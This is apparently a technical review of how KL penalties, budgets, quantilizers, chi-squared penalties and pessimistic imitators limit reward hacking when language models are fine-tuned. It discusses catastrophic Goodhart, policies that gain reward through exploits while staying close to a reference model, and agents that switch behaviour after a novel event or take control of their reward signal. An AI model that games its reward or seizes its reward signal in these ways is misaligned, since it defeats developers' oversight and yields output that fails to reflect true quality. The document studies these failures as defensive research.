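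Under the best policy, two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. This gives some protection against exploits. Suppose 10 percent of the reference's attempts at a problem are honest successes with a reward of 1, and one in a million is an exploit with the same reward. Successes still outnumber exploits by 100,000 to one under the best policy. The earlier threshold of 0.072 applies where honest attempts almost always fail, or where the policy can't learn to distinguish its successes from its failures. In the second case, honest attempts behave like a single option with an average reward of 0.1, and the exploit's reward is 0.9 higher.

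Training doesn't reliably deliver this protection. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The best policy would have kept the reference's preference for 1 over 2. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, across a range of coefficients. Most collapsed to 1, but some collapsed to 2, which the formula never favors. Chance differences in early samples can evidently decide which of two equally rewarded answers the model keeps producing, and an exploit that appears early could benefit in the same way.

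Their remedy adds a bonus to every response whose reward is above a threshold. The bonus is larger for responses that are rarer under the reference, so that the best policy produces all responses above the threshold with equal probability. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers almost equally often. However, whether a response gets the bonus depends only on its proxy reward, so the bonus would also make a high-scoring exploit as likely as the most familiar correct answer. Without the bonus, an exploit that is rarer than a correct answer under the reference stays rarer when their rewards are equal.

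### A budget on the two-step exploit

A KL budget limits how often a policy can use an exploit, however large the reward. The best policy within the budget has the same exponential form as π*, with β set to the value that uses up the budget, so the scale of the reward no longer matters.

The earlier exploit needs step A and then step B, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model. If a policy is allowed 5 nats of divergence and uses all of it on the full exploit, it can complete the exploit in about 30 percent of rollouts. If it uses all of it on A, which may be useful for honest work, it can take A in about 61.5 percent of rollouts, and the next million rollouts then contain about 60 complete exploits. Training can reward these and shift the divergence from A alone to A followed by B.

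Holding the full exploit to 1 percent of rollouts would take a budget of 0.13 nats. Even that budget would let the policy take step A in 2.8 percent of rollouts, which would give about a 94 percent chance of at least one exploit in the next million rollouts. A budget can therefore keep an exploit uncommon without preventing its discovery. The exploit frequency that a fixed budget permits also falls only slowly as the exploit gets rarer under the reference model. Five nats are enough for an exploit with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model to appear in about 20 percent of the policy's responses.

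### Rewards with extreme values

So far we have treated the exploit's advantage as a fixed number. With a learned reward model, or a reward such as trading profit, some responses may score far higher than anything developers have seen. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference model.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If a reward is light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain falls to zero as the divergence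 does. The results apply to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

Together these results mean that if the true reward is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, while its true reward is no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

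The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a high reward t to c/t, while keeping their relative frequencies the same. Since each scores more than t, together they add at least c to the average reward. The policy's divergence from the reference model is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, even though the gain in average reward doesn't.

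If the error X in the reward has P(X > t) = t^−2 for t above 1, errors above 10,000 have a probability of 1 in 100 million under the reference. Raising that probability to 1 in 1,000 requires a divergence of about 0.01 nats and adds about 20 units to the average reward, because the average error above t is 2t. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the error instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by m would require m²/2 nats, so 0.01 nats would add only 0.14 units, and adding 10 units would require 50 nats.

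With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the best penalized policy also breaks down. Z, the reference model's average of exp(R/β), is infinite for every β, so no coefficient is large enough for a best policy to exist. If we cut the example off at a score of 1,000, which has a probability of about one in a million, the threshold formula gives β ≈ 1,000/13.8, or about 72.

Training may not find every policy that is mathematically possible. In two million rollouts from the reference, the chance of seeing any score above 10,000 is about 2 percent, but about two rollouts should score above 1,000. Raising the share of responses that score above 1,000 to 1 in 100 would add 0.08 nats of divergence and again raise the mean score by about 20 units. Training would therefore need to find only a moderately extreme error to gain a great deal while staying close to the reference.

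#### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favorable result. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The error must also be independent of the true reward, a condition that is missing from the theorem's formal statement but acknowledged later in the paper. Without this condition the result is false, because an error equal to minus twice the true reward would make the proxy the negative of the true reward.

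The proxy reward R is the sum of the true reward and an error, so the exp(R/β) term in the formula for π* splits into a factor for each. If the true reward and the error are independent, the true-reward factor raises the true reward exactly as it would if there were no error, and the error factor only adds divergence from the reference model. If both are also normally distributed and the error has three times the standard deviation of the true reward, a tenth of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, whatever the value of β.

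Exploits violate this condition because they are, by definition, responses with high error and low true reward. Weaker conditions are not enough. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward approaches 1, because very high proxy scores come increasingly from the top of that range. The paper gives this limit as 0, but with either value, stronger selection eventually stops improving the true reward.

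Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and true quality to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have caused true quality to fall. They suggest that responses with high error tend to have features that people dislike, but they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

#### Tests of two reward models

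To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Rewards looked approximately normally distributed for the smaller model and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the better evidence, since no one would use a generator of random tokens as a reference model.

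A sample of 16,000 responses reveals little about those rarer than 1 in 16,000, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one earned 2.2377 but had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.02571, but its inputs, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), give 0.019. A baseline of −0.3329 would give the reported figure, so a minus sign may be missing. Either gain is tiny for that much divergence. Sampling only from the top-scoring 1.6 millionths of Llama's responses would produce the same divergence and, as Kwa and colleagues note, raise average reward far more.

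These tests suggest that the worst case is unlikely for the two models. However, they measured the distribution of reward, not error, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also did not measure dependence, which can cause overoptimization even when tails are light.

#### How likely the failure is

Kwa and colleagues object to their own result on the grounds that policies with low divergence and enormous proxy reward are only one of many families that score well. Ordinary penalized training might instead increase both reward and divergence, in which case true reward could grow too. They consider this more likely, and point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

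They then describe conditions that make the failure more likely. If training passes the average reward through a function that levels off, the policy soon has nothing to gain from more reward. It can then improve its objective only by reducing divergence, so it gives up real quality while keeping a few extreme hacks. A fixed KL budget, or a coefficient that adjusts to hit a target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, also makes hacks and quality compete for a limited amount of divergence. The policy can make room for more severe hacks by hacking less often or by lowering the quality of its other responses. Once hacks supply most of the reward, lowering that quality sacrifices less reward.

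Bounding the reward also has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would make it indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one. A pass-or-fail test suite is already bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur there in the strict sense, but an exploit can still dominate the policy whenever β is below the threshold Δ/ln(1/q).

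### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* limit how much the probability of each response can increase, whereas a KL budget limits only an average. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) introduces quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility.

A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction f, keeping their relative frequencies. No response becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference. So if the reference's responses cause an average hidden loss of k, meaning harm that the proxy reward doesn't count, the quantilizer's responses cause an average hidden loss of at most k/f. This bound holds even if we don't know which responses are harmful.

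A quantilizer with f = 0.01 can produce an exploit that appears in one in a million reference responses at most once in 10,000 responses. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(100), or 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could use the same exploit in about 38 percent of responses. Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee similar to the quantilizer's, because it makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference. Both methods leave the reference unchanged, so neither can reach an exploit gradually by first making intermediate behaviors more common, but they limit rare good solutions as strictly as they limit exploits.

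*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no method has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization when the proxy may overestimate the true reward without limit but can underestimate it only by a bounded amount. Carey shows that this fails when the proxy may greatly underestimate some responses but can overestimate them only by a bounded amount. The best guarantee then comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization. If errors are unbounded in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

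Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the reference. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in the reward on all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true reward. The quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only on a hopping robot, and only when they imitated the top 1 percent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on a hill-climbing car and on video pinball, although pinball was the only task covered by the guarantee. His quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

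The limit must also apply to a whole response or episode, because a quantilizer that picked from the top half of options at each of 20 steps could make a sequence about a million times more likely than it is under the reference. The ratio is meaningful only if the reference's small probabilities are accurate, and they may not be if the reference is itself an imitation of trusted behavior. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization*, the idea is more useful for theory than as a design to build.

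Kwa and colleagues prove another limit, for policies that keep only samples from the reference whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to the reference's own level, even though the quantilizer's guarantee still holds.

### Chi-squared penalties

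A chi-squared penalty penalizes large ratios of policy to reference probability without setting a hard limit. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that it is relevant to a learned reward model because it measures how far the model's accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to the policy's.

The argument takes two steps. The reward model's average error on the policy's responses equals the reference's average of the error multiplied by the probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

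√(1 + χ²) · ε,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. Imagine a reward model that is exactly right except that it overrates a one-in-a-million response by 100 points. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.1. If the policy gives that response 1 percent of the time, the average error rises to 1 point, almost exactly the bound. The KL divergence is still only 0.08 nats.

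Huang and colleagues add half of χ² to the KL divergence and multiply the sum by β. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). The combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. For the one-in-a-million exploit with an advantage of 1 to make up half of all responses, β would have to fall to about 0.000002 under the combined penalty, compared with 0.072 under the KL penalty.

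The two penalties differ most when an exploit scores slightly higher than honest work. Suppose the reference solves a problem correctly in 1 percent of responses, for a reward of 1, uses an exploit worth 1.1 in one response per million, and otherwise fails. At β = 0.01, the best policy under a KL penalty uses the exploit in 69 percent of responses. The best policy under the combined penalty solves the problem correctly in 93 percent of responses and uses the exploit in about one in 10,000.

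Huang and colleagues build χPO by changing one line of DPO, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO comes within roughly √(C/n) of any chosen policy, where C is that policy's average probability ratio to the reference. The number of comparisons DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered policy available, even if nobody would want that policy.

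They illustrate this with an example of four possible actions. The reference takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n). One rare action is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, as is the fourth action. A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither rare action, and the learner may then guess wrongly which of the two is valuable. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.032 (about 1/√n), a policy trained with the KL penalty takes the wrong rare action more than 99.9 percent of the time. A policy trained with the combined penalty takes it 0.8 percent of the time and earns a true reward of about 0.496.

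This comparison overstates the combined penalty's advantage, because the KL penalty does better with a larger β. In the same example, the KL penalty achieves about 0.47 at its best β, near 0.145. Huang and colleagues show that its disadvantage grows with more data, and they construct a more elaborate example in which it fails at every β.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that exploits can violate. It assumes that some policy in the available class is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty, and that human comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, collecting more comparisons will not correct the error. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

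A chi-squared penalty makes it hard for a policy to change its behavior much, whether for better or worse. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). A policy at Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats must therefore have a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000, even if all the divergence comes from harmless changes of style spread over many tokens. If the error on the reference's responses is 0.1, the bound on this policy's average error would be about 15 points. Laidlaw and colleagues also favor chi-squared divergence, but they measure it over the states and actions an agent visits instead of over its choices alone.

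## When the reference model only imitates trusted behavior

The guarantees in the previous section are relative to the reference model. But the reference may only approximate the people whom the developers trust, so a policy close to it doesn't necessarily behave like them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen and colleagues, argues that even a good imitator gives some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, and that a policy can exploit this probability with only a small increase in KL divergence.

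Let τ be the trusted demonstrators' behavior, β the imitator and π the policy. Training the imitator on human data makes KL(τ‖β) small, and a divergence penalty keeps KL(π‖β) small. Developers want KL(π‖τ) to be small too, but the other two don't guarantee this, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with a single yes-or-no (Bernoulli) choice. Suppose the demonstrators never take a forbidden action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(π‖β) is zero and KL(τ‖β) is about 0.001 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take. A chi-squared penalty would not help, because the policy and the imitator are identical and any divergence between them is zero.

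### The one-time cost of switching

A policy that copies the imitator would take the forbidden action only rarely. But an imitator that predicts a sequence also learns from the sequence so far, including the policy's own actions, so each time the policy repeats the forbidden action, it may add less to the divergence.

Suppose a Bayesian imitator of teachers allows for two kinds of teacher. An ordinary teacher leaves one reply in 1,000 empty, and a silent teacher leaves every reply empty. The prior probability of a silent teacher is 1 in 10,000. The table gives the total divergence from the imitator, in nats, for a policy that always leaves its reply empty.

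| Consecutive empty replies | Both kinds of teacher possible | Only ordinary teachers possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 691 |

After two empty replies, the imitator puts 99 percent of its weight on the silent teacher, so it predicts more silence. The total divergence cannot exceed log(10,000), or 9.21 nats, however long the silence lasts.

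Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computable way of predicting a sequence and gives each program a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), so simpler predictors start with more weight. Call the resulting mixture ξ. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes x. Let U be the proxy reward over the agent's lifetime, h the history so far, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the highest achievable expected proxy reward, some policy π exceeds v and satisfies

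KL(π‖ξ) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

The third term is the length of a number that tells the program what value to aim for, and d is a constant that does not depend on the event, the date or the length of the agent's life. (The paper prints the bound as Δ/log 2, which is also true but looser if the logarithm is natural.)

The proof builds a twin for every predictor ν in the mixture. The twin behaves like ν until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Until E happens, ν and its twin make identical predictions, so no data about the demonstrators can change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the mixture gives any later sequence of actions at least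 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the mixture's is thus at most Δ·ln 2, regardless of the number of actions.

The event E can be unrelated to the exploit. A policy can imitate ξ exactly until something simple and new happens, adding no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget to switch behavior. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal. The demonstrators may never have done anything like this, but the theorem still applies because the imitator has no evidence about what they would do after E.

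How much protection this removes depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed per response. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for single answers. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 555 nats in 55,500 tokens. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the divergence required, and a very simple behavior can require much less, as in the silent teacher example.

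### Why more data helps so little

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented have higher K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived", because some very large numbers, such as powers of two, have very short descriptions. After a trillion steps the next power of two is 2^40, and after a trillion trillion it is 2^80. Writing the exponent in binary takes six bits in the first case and seven in the second. A trillion times more data therefore adds about one bit to the event's complexity and about 0.7 nats to the theorem's upper limit on a safe budget.

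The next power of two always arrives before the history has doubled in length. The proposition allows the event to be arbitrarily far in the future, where a real agent might never reach it, so its extremely slow growth rate somewhat overstates the practical problem. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

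Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. Total variation ignores probability ratios, so the policy gains most by moving as much probability as possible to the best-scoring action. With a limit of 0.1, the policy could, in almost 10 percent of cases, use an exploit that the demonstrators would never use. A finite limit on KL divergence from the demonstrators themselves would rule out that exploit.

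### A teacher that says nothing

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had only been trained to predict text. The policy plays a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral plays the student and is also the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scores how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1, and the policy receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

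The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and raising the penalty enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning. They therefore built a KL budget for the whole episode into the policy. At each token, the network outputs a proposed distribution and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The code then mixes the proposal with Mixtral's distribution so that the divergence from Mixtral equals that share of the budget. During training, the researchers gradually raised the budget from zero to either 10 or 20 nats.

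When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the policy could collect many of these half-points in one episode. It also stopped leaving blank lines between turns to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the policy to remove the blank lines or guarantee silence, but it still used almost all of the allowed divergence to move toward silence, with moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, as in the example of the two kinds of teacher.

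GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat policies in 84.7 percent of comparisons and over the 20-nat policies in 88.7 percent. It chose the 10-nat policies over the 20-nat ones 82.3 percent of the time, so the tighter budget reduced the damage.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the policy moved further from human conversation than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,026 times has a divergence of 10 nats. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but they had no training data to check. The calculation also assumes that the policy always stays silent. If it stayed silent in only half of its episodes, the reference would have to do so about once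 in two billion times for the divergence to reach 10 nats.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event, and the exploit was at worst rude. The results come from six policies trained on one task, after the researchers discarded a seventh, a 10-nat run that had earned much less reward than the others. Developers also usually start from an instruction-tuned model, which probably leaves replies empty less often than a raw base model does, so switching to silence might require more divergence from the reference model.

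The reference also makes this kind of exploit easier to discover. Once a few replies are empty, Mixtral itself tends to keep giving empty replies. A policy that tries a few will therefore often continue for the rest of the episode, so training doesn't have to find a whole episode of silence by chance.

### Total and per-token budgets

If switching adds to the divergence only once, a longer episode gives the policy more time to benefit from it. Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so by this measure the lower divergence per token did not make the teacher behave more like Mixtral.

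Divergence budgets of 20 nats over a 512-token transcript and 10 nats over a 256-token transcript both average about 0.04 nats per token, but only the 20-nat budget is large enough for the policy to stay silent reliably. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

A commenter in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly expects a KL penalty to keep sentences natural without restraining long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The teacher experiment is consistent with this, although staying silent takes little long-term planning.

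### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the design. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as plausible, itself included, so a smaller α admits more models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

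Suppose two models of a driver remain in the set. One predicts braking with probability 0.9 and swerving with 0.1, and the other predicts braking with 0.8 and honking with 0.2. The imitator brakes with probability 0.8, asks for help with probability 0.2, and never swerves or honks. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would sometimes swerve, and a policy trained against it could make swerving much more common.

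If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The imitator's probability is in the denominator of the KL ratio, so any policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. A policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The true demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times its prior weight.

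Such an imitator would be useless if it asked for help all the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probability of asking, taken over all steps, is finite. The imitator may still ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. For instance, the bound allows the probability to fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

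In a small simulation, the imitator also learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. It chose among 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, one of which was correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or at about 4 percent of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit over bad recommendations. The theorem guarantees far less than this. With the simulation's values, it limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10^50, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768.

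Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model. It requires a posterior over an enormous class of possible demonstrators, and the proofs assume that the class contains the real one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Setting α requires estimating the true demonstrator's prior weight, and they have no general advice on how to do that. An ensemble of trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Several models trained on similar text could all overestimate the probability of silence, or of some worse behavior, in the same way.

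Long outputs create another difficulty. If the lowest probabilities added up to 0.99 at every token, a 500-token response would have only a 0.7 percent chance of finishing without a request for help.

### Related proposals since 2024

Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2025. Later that year, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) described a method that also relies on agreement between models but is practical to compute. It draws a candidate output from one of k models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all k. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

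A lack of overlap again limits the method. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Keeping that bound below 5 percent takes 29 rounds, and the safety guarantee would then allow 29 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues warn that for ordinary language models, the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They tested the method on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its images. None of the selected images contained a hidden number, and with R = 4 the method never abstained. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely.

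*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies this method to abstain less. When every candidate fails, one version of its algorithm effectively flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the better-supported rejected candidates. This makes the system more useful, but a pessimistic imitator does the reverse when its models disagree. The original method and the modified version both choose among existing models' outputs rather than optimize a reward, so they don't show what would happen if a policy trained against the consensus.

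*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, by fine-tuning the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. If this result holds more widely, developers could rely less on the reference model, but they would depend on the reward model being pessimistic about the right responses.

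Others object that imitation is too restrictive. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that wherever past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behavior is probably a good guide to normal behavior too. A third disagreed because people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently superhuman" performance but acknowledge that it could limit what a more capable system achieves.

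*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) partly answers this objection. Its agent also asks a mentor for help, but is guaranteed to achieve high reward rather than to imitate the mentor closely, even when some mistakes are permanent and the mentor is not optimal. The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the bound on its losses worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

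*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports keeping the penalty if it is strict. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. However, a tight enough KL penalty toward a starting distribution over policies lets the agent improve on present performance. The proof takes the starting distribution as given, so it doesn't address how much protection is lost when that distribution only imitates trusted behavior.

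## Experiments in which a second reward model stands in for human judgment

How far a policy can usefully diverge from its reference depends on where the reward model stops being accurate. Finding that point requires measuring the true reward at many levels of divergence, which for open-ended writing takes a great many human judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the need for so many judgments by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They called it the *gold* model and defined its score as the true reward.

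### The 2022 design

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-series policies against these proxies and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization. The policies, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, started from a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and that model also served as the reference.

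The researchers optimized with PPO, in most runs without a divergence penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling. The divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score lower than a given response on the proxy. Under the reference, u takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Under best-of-n its density is n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can win and the other n − 1 must then score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

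KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the formula is an upper bound and is tight only under certain assumptions. It overstates the divergence when the reference model often produces the same answers. If the reference has only two answers and gives each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

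### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues set the reference's average gold score to zero and wrote d for √KL. Their data then fitted

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted and depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The square root is a natural scale because the best possible gain from normally distributed rewards is proportional to √KL. The researchers attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which its scores are unreliable.

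Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, which satisfy α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β − β log d = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

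(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Using the reinforcement learning law to set a KL budget requires a precise estimate of α/β. The gold score peaks at 7.4 nats if the ratio is 2 and at 11.0 nats if it is 2.2. The same 10 percent increase in the ratio moves the best-of-n peak by only 21 percent.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the law still predicted the gold score well. This extended d only from 2.4 to 3.2, however. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference. The researchers kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

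Larger proxies tolerated more optimization. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

### How the two methods use divergence

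Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference, and its divergence grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended, so changes accumulate, including some that don't affect reward. The researchers therefore advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimized, although it gives clean trends within one method. For example, 10 nats is enough for best-of-60,000 but may represent a fairly modest amount of PPO training.

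The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

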